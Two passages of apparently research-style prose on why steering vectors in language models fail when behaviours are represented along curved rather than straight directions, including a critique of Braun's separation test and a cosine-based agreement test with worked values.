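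Braun concludes that steering vectors fail when no single direction can approximate how the model represents a behaviour. Curvature could cause this, since on a full circle a fixed vector moves half of all starting points backward. But differences between pairs also scatter when the questions vary in ways unrelated to the behaviour, and moving along a curve wouldn't fix that. He found that the groups stayed separate along other directions even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence, because he tested the separation on the same 1,000 activations he used to find the directions, and in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always divide that many points perfectly.

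For a scalar quantity, averaging over many texts removes most of the unrelated variation, which makes the agreement test easier to interpret. The test compares each step between the averages for evenly spaced values with the overall vector from the first value to the last. If the steps are equally long, their average cosine similarity to that vector is the straight-line distance between the two ends divided by the length of the path, so the test checks whether distances add up over the whole range. The result is 1 for a magnitude direction, 0.64 for a half circle and 0 for a closed loop. With steps of 15 counts from 8 to 143, it is 0.33 for the thermometer code and 0.13 for the ten-feature place code. The closer the result is to 1, the more safely a researcher can reuse one vector across the range.
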